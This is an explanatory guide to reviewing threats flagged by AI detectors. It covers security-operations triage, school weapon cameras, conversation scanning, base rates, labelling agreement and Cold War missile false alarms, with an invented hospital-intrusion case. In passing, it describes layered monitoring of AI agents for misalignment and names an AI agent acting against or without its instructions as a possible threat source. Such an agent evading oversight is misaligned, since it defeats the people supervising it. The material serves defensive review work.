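# How to review a threat flagged by AI: a checklist for threat type, evidence, impact, source and mitigation

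## What the reviewer of an AI-flagged threat has to decide

Threat review means deciding whether a warning points to a real danger and what to do about it. Security guards, police dispatchers and computer security teams did this work long before AI. Reviewers now get many of their warnings from AI software that searches network logs, chat conversations, camera footage and the actions of other AI systems for signs of an attack, a violent plan, a weapon or an AI agent acting against its instructions.

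A detector is an AI system that flags possible threats, and each item it flags is an alert. A reviewer decides what the alert means and what to do about it. The reviewer can be a person or an AI system working under a person's authority. Dismissing an alert means closing it without action, while escalating it means passing it on for deeper investigation or for action.

### From detector to action

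AI-flagged threats follow much the same route wherever detectors are used. The detector scores items in a stream of data, and any item that scores above a set level becomes an alert. One or more reviewers then examine the alert and its context. If they do not dismiss it, someone acts on it, often a person or team other than the reviewer, such as a network engineer, an account-enforcement team or a police officer. The following four settings show how this process varies.

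- In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, one tier of analysts sorts the alerts, a second investigates and escalates, and a third hunts for hidden attackers, according to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.
- In an AI company's scans of user conversations, automated systems flag an account and trained staff read the exchange in context, a process set out in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).
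- In camera weapon detection, software from the company Omnilert flags gun-like objects, the company's staff check the images, and school officials decide whether to involve the police, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains.
- In the monitoring of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as running code on their own, several automated layers examine the agent's activity before a human responds, an arrangement described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

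A reviewer usually joins this process late, after other people or filters have removed some of the alerts. In a SOC, filters may suppress alerts that look harmless before any analyst sees them. Matthews reports that Baltimore County in Maryland has connected Omnilert to more than 7,000 school cameras, and that the state's education inspector general found that the monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Whoever reviews the remaining 4% is relying on someone else's judgement about the rest. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and that only validated alerts go to the police. Other school staff receive the same notifications, but for awareness only.

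OpenAI's conversation reviewers have more possible outcomes to choose from. They decide whether the activity breaks the company's policies or suggests that the user may carry out violence, whether it needs a more detailed human review, or whether they can dismiss it or move it down the queue. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, and the company notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Most bans involve only the company and the user. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, including warnings and limits on sharing. Users can appeal, so a closed case may return for review.

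For agent monitoring, OpenAI lists four layers that come before human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. AI therefore does much of the reviewing as well as the detecting.

### False alarms and misses

Review can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert where there is no real threat. A miss is a real threat that the detector did not flag, or that it flagged and a reviewer dismissed.

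The reviewer has to name the threat before anyone can say whether an alert was false, which makes false alarms harder to count than the definition suggests. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert's staff forwarded to Baltimore County schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to police. Plaintiffs suing the company say that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, since some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica pistol in a school corridor is a false alarm if the threat is a student about to shoot someone, but not if the threat is someone bringing in an object that people will take for a gun.

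Ndichu and colleagues offer more formal measures for SOCs. Their false positive rate is the number of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, divided by the number of all harmless alerts:

false positive rate = (harmless alerts labelled malicious) ÷ (all harmless alerts)

This measures the reviewers' mistakes separately from the detector's, which happen before an analyst applies a label. The survey pairs it with the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and with the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A site has alert fatigue when one or more of the three exceeds what the site can tolerate.

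Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst there who dismissed every alert would be right about 99.99% of the time but miss every attack, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a reviewer's work when attacks are this rare.

A detector can miss a threat. A student injured in the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but did not identify the gunman's pistol before the shots. The student's lawyers point to limits of camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has yet ruled on those claims. People can also miss a threat that the detector has flagged. *CORTEX (2025)*, a paper on using AI agents to sort security alerts, cites the data breach at the US retailer Target, where the security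 vendor's system raised alerts but the organisation overlooked them among the many others.

False alarms can lead to missed attacks. Analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms start to write blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, or rely on the tool's own score, and a capable attacker can hide in the resulting blind spots. A false alarm leads to an extra investigation, while a miss lets an attack through, so *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage (2026)* treats triage, the first sorting of alerts, as cost-sensitive.

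An outsider cannot tell whether an organisation refers too many cases or too few without knowing how many alerts it received and how they turned out. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but published no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so that number could be far too high or far too low.

### Why "is the detector right?" is too narrow a question

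The reviewer has to decide more than whether the alert is correct, because a yes or no leaves out most of what the next person to handle the threat needs to know.

The reviewer first has to decide what caused the alert. *HESP (2026)*, a paper on AI agents that triage security alerts, describes an alert for a spike in failed logins and errors on a group of web servers. It looks like credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords in bulk. But the same signs could come from a different attack, a security scan that the organisation authorised, a routine health check that the detector misread, or an administration page left open to the public internet. In each case the detector is right that something unusual happened, but the causes call for different responses, and the authorised scan may need none. The paper therefore defines the end of triage as a verdict on the cause, with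 the evidence for it.

The detector's estimate of whether a threat is real also leaves out how much harm the threat could do. Suppose two alerts each have a one in twenty chance of being real, but one concerns a prank on a company's public web page and the other a shutdown of a hospital's patient records. It would be foolish to handle them alike. Timing matters too. If the harm is three weeks off, the reviewer can write to the organisation at risk and wait for an answer, but if it is an hour off, the reviewer may have to act on what is already on the screen.

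The reviewer also has to decide who is behind the activity. A thief and a hired tester can run the same commands on the same network. Only the tester has permission, but that seldom appears in the detector's input data.

Even when a reviewer judges a threat correctly, the response can be wrong or never come. Police went to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County over an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. According to 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean legal column, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over gun violence in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and eight months later the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

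### The checklist

There is no single standard checklist for reviewing threats flagged by AI. Practice varies by field, and some organisations keep theirs private. OpenAI, for example, says it uses "structured criteria" to assess the overall risk in serious cases, but its public account does not list them. The six questions in the table combine practice from several fields. The requirement for a cause backed by evidence comes from SOC triage, and the row on past cases is based on the statistics of rare events. The questions about behaviour over time and about the target, means and timing of a possible attack come from the review of conversations.

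| Row | Question for the reviewer | What a complete answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type | What would be happening if this alert were real? | A named threat, specific enough to turn out wrong; who or what it endangers; the innocent explanations that would produce the same signs |
| Past cases | How often do alerts like this one turn out to be real? | A group of comparable cases; how many there were and how many were real; the resulting base rate, as a range if the cases are few; how this case differs from them |
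| Evidence | Which facts separate the threat from its innocent explanations? | Each fact and where it came from; how much more probable it is if the threat is real than if it is not; the facts still missing; a revised probability |
| Source | Who or what is behind the activity? | A candidate, or "unknown"; the reviewer's confidence and the grounds for it; the other candidates, including a hijacked account or an AI agent acting without instructions |
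| Impact and its horizon | How bad could the harm be, how soon could it begin and how long would it last? | The likely harm and the worst credible harm; the people or systems affected; the earliest time it could start; how long the effects would last and whether anyone could undo them |
| Response | What should happen now, and who will do it? | An action and the reason it fits the probability and the harm; its cost if the alert is false; a named person and a deadline; who else must hear of the decision; what would change it |

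The reviewer can enter "unknown" in any row if they also note what information would settle the question. Missing information is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI, for example, keeps its criteria for police referrals flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of planned violence in a conversation.

Reviewers can fill in the rows in any order. When harm could begin within minutes, it makes sense to start with the impact row, take an easily reversed step, and then return to the other rows. The organisation should settle some questions before any alert arrives. In a column, 정 argues that a company that scans conversations needs to decide in advance when to alert outsiders, who makes that decision, and how to weigh a threat's specificity, target and imminence. 정 also calls for a tamper-proof record of the reasons and approvals.

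### The hospital case

We can try out each row on a single invented case. The provider, user, security firm and hospital group are fictional, as are all the numbers, but the general situation is real. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that since February 2024 the company has disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies.

An AI provider runs a detector over conversations with its assistant. The detector flags an account that seems to be preparing an intrusion into a hospital network, and a reviewer opens the alert.

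- The account is 19 days old. Its holder pays with a personal card and connects through a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location.
- Over the past four days the user has sent 62 messages about one named hospital group, which runs three hospitals.
- The user asked the assistant to list the group's computers that are reachable from the internet, to adapt a published script so that it would test the group's remote-login page for a known flaw, and to explain how someone could get from a reception-desk computer to the server that holds patient records.
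- One message asks which backup systems hospitals of that size usually run.
- The assistant helped with the list, declined to adapt the script and asked whether the user had permission.
- The user replied that the hospital group had hired their employer, a security firm, to test its defences, and that the test would begin at 22:00 on Friday, 61 hours after the alert.
- The user named the firm but supplied no contract or letter of authorisation.
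- None of the messages mentions money, ransom or a grudge against the hospitals.
- The provider cannot see the hospital group's network and does not know whether anyone has already tried the login page.
- The account is still open. Nobody at the provider has contacted the user, the firm or the hospital group.

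## Naming the threat and its innocent explanations

A detector usually gives a short label, such as "weapon" or "cyberattack preparation", which a reviewer cannot test because it does not describe a particular event. In the threat-type row of the checklist, the reviewer rewrites the label as a claim about who would be doing what to whom, by what means, and how far they have got.

For the hospital alert, the claim could read: "The holder of this account is preparing to break into the hospital group's network without permission, through its remote-login page, to reach the patient-records server. So far they have a list of the group's exposed computers." The claim is false if the hospital group gave permission.

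The claim does not mention ransom, and no message mentions money. The user asked about backup systems, and ransomware gangs often destroy backups before demanding payment, but a tester might ask the same question. A reviewer who writes "ransomware" is guessing at a motive, and colleagues who read the label later may mistake the guess for a finding.

### Kind and stage

The reviewer should record the kind of threat separately from its stage. Four stages cover most cases:

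- **Talk:** someone expresses a wish or an intention but has taken no step towards it.
- **Preparation:** they gather information, tools or access.
- **Attempt:** they try to carry out the plan and have not succeeded.
- **Success:** they have broken in or done the harm.

A threat can move from one stage to the next without changing type. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In November 2021 an attacker entered one of the centre's servers through a database account that had no password. About a month earlier, the same internet address had scanned the centre's network on five different days, which set off five alerts. The break-in set off none. The next alert came two minutes after it, when the captured server began scanning 250 outside machines. "Intrusion"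 would fit all of these alerts, but the early ones called for blocking an address and the later one for taking a server offline.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules that don't separate successful from unsuccessful malicious actions cause analysts significantly more work.

Reviewers often cannot see the latest stage a threat has reached. In the hospital case, the provider cannot see the login page, so the accurate entry is "preparation, possibly attempt". This records the stage the evidence shows and the furthest stage it does not rule out.

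### Benign triggers

A false alarm is either a misfire or a benign trigger. In a misfire, the detector mistakes one thing for another. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weapon detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In a benign trigger, the detector correctly recognises an activity that has a legitimate reason. The 21 security practitioners questioned for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

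Mistaken detections and correct detections of authorised activity need different remedies. An engineer can correct a detector that confuses crisps with guns. But if a detector flags an authorised scan, making it less sensitive to scans would also make it miss unauthorised ones. It is better to keep a record of who has permission to scan, and when.

Yang and colleagues measured how common benign triggers are. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts, dated 2018 to 2022, from the research centre's SOC, along with its reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

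| Cause of the alert | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The alert was correct but the activity had a legitimate reason | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | The researchers could not confidently determine the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

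The figures for attempts and benign triggers are minimums. The researchers counted an attempt only if the centre's automatic blocking system had stopped it, and a benign trigger only if they and two SOC analysts found clear evidence of a legitimate reason. The unknown alerts may include more of both, as well as misfires and attacks that the SOC missed. The 0.01% figure for true attacks that Ndichu and colleagues cite also needs care, because the 1,114 alerts behind it came from just three attacks, and the database break-in produced 1,101 of them.

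Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off about 2.7 million alerts, nearly a fifth of the total. Most of these came from checks for a single software flaw in early 2022, so the share is likely to differ at other organisations. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system.

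Many researchers sort alerts into only two groups. In the formal scheme in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, for example, every alert's true label is either malicious or benign. The scheme has no separate label for a failed attack or an authorised test. Yang and colleagues warn that a detector trained to treat failed attacks and authorised tests as malicious may produce even more irrelevant alerts.

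### What a list of categories needs

Real cases don't always fit exactly one category, although *SoK* (2026), a paper on responding to cyber incidents, says a taxonomy should aim for categories that are mutually exclusive and comprehensive. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,076 sentences from reports on cyberattacks. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). Of the 1,281 sentences that described any technique, 40% described two or more. The other 795 sentences matched none.

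A usable list needs definitions, examples of borderline cases, an "unclear" option and a rule for cases that fit two categories.

**Borderline examples.** Two researchers sorted AI incidents for *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022). Their agreement averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.43 for the category "AI recruitment". One put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, and the other put them under supervision of workers. A worked example showing where such dismissals belong could have prevented the disagreement.

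The examples also have to match the rules. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies how organisations and authorities respond to AI incidents. Its written rule puts a regulator's fine under enforcement and financial remedies under compensation. But one of its worked examples puts a regulator's $10 million fine under both, so two careful people could follow the guide and choose different labels.

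A reviewer can enter "unclear" for the threat type when the evidence does not support a specific one. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children and left 112 without a category for the harm to the individual, because the published accounts did not support one. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) instead assumed the worst when information was missing. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, it coded the case as if the decision had been a mistake. Assuming the worst makes sense in a study of possible harms, but in threat review it would turn every missing fact into a sign of danger. A reviewer who enters "unclear" can still describe the worst credible outcome in the impact row.

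A threat can fit two categories, so reviewers need a rule for choosing between them. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two people independently labelled 20 AI failures and agreed on all of them. Both labelled a model's invented legal citations by consequence (legal liability) rather than cause (model error), but labelled a self-driving car's mistake by its cause. Agreement on 20 cases is encouraging, but a larger team would need the rule in writing. For threats, it makes sense to label by the most serious harm still in question, since that determines who needs to know, and to keep the other category as a second label.

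Existing lists meet these needs unevenly. ATT&CK has detailed definitions and examples of real use, and an analyst can apply several techniques to one case. However, it has no "unclear" label and does not cover every attack. Yang and colleagues found no suitable technique for 7 of their 227 attacks and had to invent two labels. ATT&CK's categories also change. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to its *Updates* (2026). Positive Technologies notes that some techniques now appear under both. MITRE released another version in October, according to its release notes, so reviewers should record which version they used.

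MITRE ATLAS applies the same scheme of tactics and techniques to attacks on AI systems. Its maintainers have added case studies, which can serve as examples, and a filter for technique maturity, according to a notice published alongside Bergeron and Robbins (2025), *Get in Sync with ATT&CK*. Maturity describes a technique in general, so the reviewer still has to record how far this attacker has got.

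OpenAI's usage policies forbid breaking into other people's systems, among other conduct. Whether a case fits that category depends on permission, whereas ATT&CK gives a technique the same label whether a thief or a hired tester uses it. A case that fits two prohibitions causes little trouble because the company can act on one violation, and its reviewers can send unclear cases for closer human review. But a list of prohibitions does not show how far a plan has progressed. For the hospital alert, the reviewer could take the means from ATT&CK and the possible violation from the provider's policy, then add the plan's stage and what evidence there is about permission.

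### Would another reviewer choose the same label?

An organisation can test its categories by having two people label the same cases independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree. Like overall accuracy, this percentage is misleading when threats are rare, because two people who call almost everything harmless will nearly always agree.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

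κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the two people disagree more often than chance would predict. Popchanovska and colleagues publish the counts for two people who labelled 300 records. For the rare label "conflict of interest protections", the counts were:

| | Second person: yes | Second person: no | Total |
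|---|---|---|---|
| **First person: yes** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **First person: no** | 7 | 290 | 297 |
| **Total** | 8 | 292 | 300 |

They agreed on 291 of the 300 records, or 97.0%. To find the chance agreement, suppose that each had applied the label at random, but as often as they really did:

- Both would say yes in (3 ÷ 300) × (8 ÷ 300) = 0.03% of records.
- Both would say no in (297 ÷ 300) × (292 ÷ 300) = 96.36% of records.
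- Chance agreement is therefore about 96.4%.

So κ = (0.970 − 0.964) ÷ (1 − 0.964) ≈ 0.17, which is poor. For "court and law enforcement interventions", the same two people agreed on almost the same percentage of records, 97.3%, but κ was 0.91 because they both applied that label to the same 50 records and disagreed on only eight. The rare label usually matters most in threat review.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a good κ, a measure of agreement. A common scale calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha is a similar measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.67 and 0.80. Small samples also make scores uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents and found a κ of 0.20. With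 only 17 risks to compare, the 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance.

People who label threats and AI incidents tend to reach moderate or substantial agreement. On a random sample of 150 incidents, Jiao and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. The κ was 0.58 for whether to flag a plausible worst case. Ryan and colleagues reached an average κ of 0.68 across 114 attack techniques. Even after they relabelled difficult sentences and discussed disagreements, 49 techniques fell short of the 0.7 target. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a κ of 0.76 on a similar task, and the recurring disagreements were written into its labelling guide.

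Jiao and colleagues found some of the weakest agreement on whether a use was improper or malicious. The hospital case depends on a similar judgement about intent, so a second reviewer should label such cases before seeing the first reviewer's answer. Disagreement would show that the label needs more evidence or a clearer rule, though two reviewers who agree could still be making the same mistake.

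### Four explanations for the hospital alert

The reviewer now writes down the explanations that could account for the user's messages. For each one, the reviewer also writes down an observation that would be likely if that explanation were true and unlikely if any of the others were.

| Explanation | What would be happening | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | The user plans to enter the network without permission | The hospital group finds that the user has tried to get past its real login page, and says that it authorised no such test |
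| Authorised test | The group has hired the user's firm to test its defences | The group's head of security, reached through a number that the provider found independently, confirms the firm, the user and the Friday start |
| Training exercise | The user is practising on a copy of the network | The address that the user wants the script to test belongs to a training company's practice system, and the company confirms the exercise |
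| Fiction | The user is researching a novel or a game | A draft from before the alert contains scenes that use these details, and the user accepts a script that cannot work |

Most of what the provider knows fits an authorised test as well as it fits an intrusion. The user's reply about a hired security firm makes training and fiction less likely, because either would mean the user had lied about the purpose. The reply is much weaker evidence that the user is a tester rather than a thief, because a thief would also have good reason to claim permission.

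Intelligence analysts use a more formal version of this exercise, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which researchers have tested in experiments. Even with the simple version, the reviewer can work out what to ask next. In this case, the most useful question is whether the hospital group booked a test, and only someone outside the provider can answer it.

The label also determines which team receives the case. For example, a provider might have an enforcement team that closes accounts, a verification team that checks customers' documents, and an incident team that can contact outside organisations.

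- If the reviewer writes "hacking, policy breach", the enforcement team closes the account. A thief would still have the list of computers, and the hospital group would know nothing about it. A real tester would lose a tool shortly before the job.
- If the reviewer writes "authorised test", the verification team emails the user for a letter of authorisation. A thief could forge one, or simply not reply before Friday night.
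- If the reviewer writes "fiction", the case may close without anyone checking whether the login page is real.

None of these labels would get the case to the people who can ask the hospital group about the test. A better entry is "possible network intrusion; preparation, possibly attempt; permission unconfirmed", with the three innocent explanations listed beneath it. The case then goes to the incident team, who can see that they still need to find out whether the test was permitted.

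## Using past cases to estimate how often such alerts are real

The reviewer of the hospital alert has named the threat and listed three innocent explanations for the same messages. In the next row of the checklist, the reviewer estimates how often alerts like this one turn out to be real. This share, called the base rate, is usually much lower than people expect, even when the detector is good.

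### Why an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to guess something close to 99% because the test is "99% accurate".

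The same arithmetic applies to the AI provider's detector. Suppose it scans 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which involve a real plan to break into a network. It flags 90% of the real threats and 0.5% of the harmless sessions.

- Real threats flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Precision: 90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

About one alert in 57 is real, so more than 98% are false. The detector is still useful, because a session picked at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a threat. But it misses ten real threats, which reviewers never see.

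Catching more threats would barely change this. Reducing false alarms would change it a great deal:

| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Catches every real threat | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Flags 0.25% of harmless sessions | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| Flags 0.05% of harmless sessions | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Flags 0.009% of harmless sessions | 90 | 90 | 50% |

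Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer network with one security officer, about 100,000 logged events a day and two intrusions. For two thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that caught both intrusions could flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, the officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these traffic figures. No experiments had yet tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

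A false alarm rate of 0.5% sounds low because it compares false alarms with the huge number of harmless sessions. Axelsson, quoted in Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), advises comparing them with the number of intrusions one expects to find. By that measure, the provider's detector produces 50 false alerts for every real threat.

The reviewer should start from 1.8%, which already accounts for the detector's flag. Treating the flag as further evidence of danger would count it twice. The figure is also uncertain, because the provider can only estimate how many real threats pass through its system. With 50 real threats instead of 100, precision would be 0.9%, and with 200 it would be 3.5%. "About 1% to 3.5%" is a fairer entry, which the reviewer can revise after weighing the evidence in this case.

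### Choosing which cases to compare

The 1.8% covers every alert from the detector, but some kinds of alert will be real more often than others. A closer comparison would use past alerts from the same detector, the same rule and the same kind of user.

The share of alerts that turn out to be real depends on the detector, its settings and any filtering before review. If engineers lower the score needed for an alert, the old count no longer applies. For example, the share of Baltimore County's alerts that needed police covers only the alerts the monitoring service forwarded, so it can't serve as a base rate for raw alerts from another school's cameras.

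The estimate should use past alerts from the same rule. A rule that flags a named target together with a request for attack code will probably be right more often than one that flags the word "exploit". Averaging the two would underestimate the first rule's accuracy and overestimate the second's.

**Past cases should involve the same kind of user.** Professional testers trigger intrusion rules as part of their job, as they did at the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied. So an alert about a verified security company belongs in a different group from one about a 19-day-old personal account.

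The reviewer should count incidents rather than alerts. One attack can set off hundreds of alerts, as the database break-in at that centre did, so counting each alert would make a single attack look like many.

Each extra condition for including a past case leaves fewer cases to compare. It makes sense to use the narrowest group that still has enough checked cases, and to choose it before looking at how those cases turned out. Otherwise the reviewer can keep changing the group until it supports a hunch.

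The reviewer also needs to note how the present case differs from the past cases. In March 1980, US warning systems detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands. In a White House memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) called launches from that site "not unusual". But the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers called a conference to assess the threat. The launches were part of a training exercise, but the officers were right to notice the one feature that earlier launches did not explain.

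### When past cases are few or nobody checked them

Suppose the provider's records contain 12 earlier alerts in which a user asked about breaking into a named hospital's network, and reviewers dismissed all 12. In three cases, someone contacted the hospital, which confirmed that it had authorised a test. In the other nine, the reviewer only read the conversation and found the user's explanation believable. Summarising these as "12 similar cases, none real" would therefore overstate the evidence.

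Only those three cases tell us much. A dismissal is a reviewer's opinion, and if nobody checks it, later reviewers can repeat the same mistake. For example, the first reviewer might believe a user who claims to be a tester, the second might cite the first case, and by the tenth there seems to be a solid record of harmless testers.

Three checked cases are also too few to estimate the rate of real threats. If none of *n* independent cases is a real threat, the highest reasonably plausible rate is the one at which *n* harmless cases in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For large *n*, this is about 3 ÷ *n*.

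| Checked cases, none real | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |

The hospital reviewer should therefore keep the wider group's rate of 1.8% and record the three checked cases beside it.

An organisation can improve its records by fully investigating a random sample of dismissed alerts. The sample has to be random because reviewers otherwise tend to check cases that already look suspicious. Even if investigating 300 dismissals turns up no real threats, up to 1% of all dismissals could still be mistakes, which would mean up to 50 missed threats among 5,000 dismissals.

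Reviewers should record the cause of each false alarm as well as the verdict. A note such as "Authorised test, confirmed by the hospital" helps the next reviewer much more than "closed, benign". In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher argues for analysing false positives as deeply as true ones.

### A trial that exposed false alarms

A new detector has no past cases, but an organisation can collect some before relying on it. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried CurvePoint's Wi-AI, a system that looks for concealed weapons by analysing how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that Hempfield was one of 15 school districts expected to test it.

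TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the Wi-AI system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman gave no exact figure but said the result was "not near 95%". The school switched the system off, will get a refund and is keeping its older walk-through detector. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

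Even 95% might not have been enough. If it meant the system would correctly clear 95% of unarmed people, a school with 1,000 students arriving each morning would still get 50 false alarms a day. The trial exposed this kind of problem while false alarms were still only test results.

Trials are much less informative about misses. Hundreds of harmless bags pass a school's sensors every day, but a gun hardly ever does, so to measure misses, testers have to carry weapons or realistic replicas past the sensors.

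### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Officers on both sides of the Cold War had to review computer warnings of nuclear attack within minutes. US warnings went through NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, had their own screens.

These officers had plenty of past cases. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess possible threats to North America. None involved a real attack. By the arithmetic above, that record alone could not rule out a real-attack rate of 2%, which is far too high to ignore when the threat is nuclear war. The officers needed independent checks, and they had satellites that detect the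 heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and both Pentagon command posts showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Engineers had been testing attack-simulation software, and its output had somehow reached the live display, according to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

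Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the pattern on the officers' screens had every sign of an all-out attack, unlike earlier false warnings. Satellites and radars had detected no launches, which showed that the warning was false. NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By the time the alert ended, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Weeks later, when the warning was known to be false, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the outset.

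At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

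Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the displays followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A faulty chip had been randomly inserting 2s into routine messages that should have shown zero missiles.

The November 1979 alert had already shown that the computers could display a false attack, and the officers could have had a more recent precedent. On 28 May, for about six seconds, SAC's screen had shown 2,020 missiles and the backup post's 9,000. Nobody called a conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, infers that staff attributed the display to a random failure, although NORAD did begin a technical investigation. NORAD believed such computer faults happened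 two or three times a year but had kept no records of them. The existing records covered thousands of routine conferences set off by sensor readings or changes to the sensors, but they could not show how often computer faults produced false missile warnings.

On 6 June the false missiles reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The reconstruction criticises this because everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's early alerts as prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape a real attack. Dismissing a real attack would have been just as harmful as before, even though the earlier error made it much more likely that the new alert was false. SAC later changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with data directly from the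 sensors before alerting the crews.

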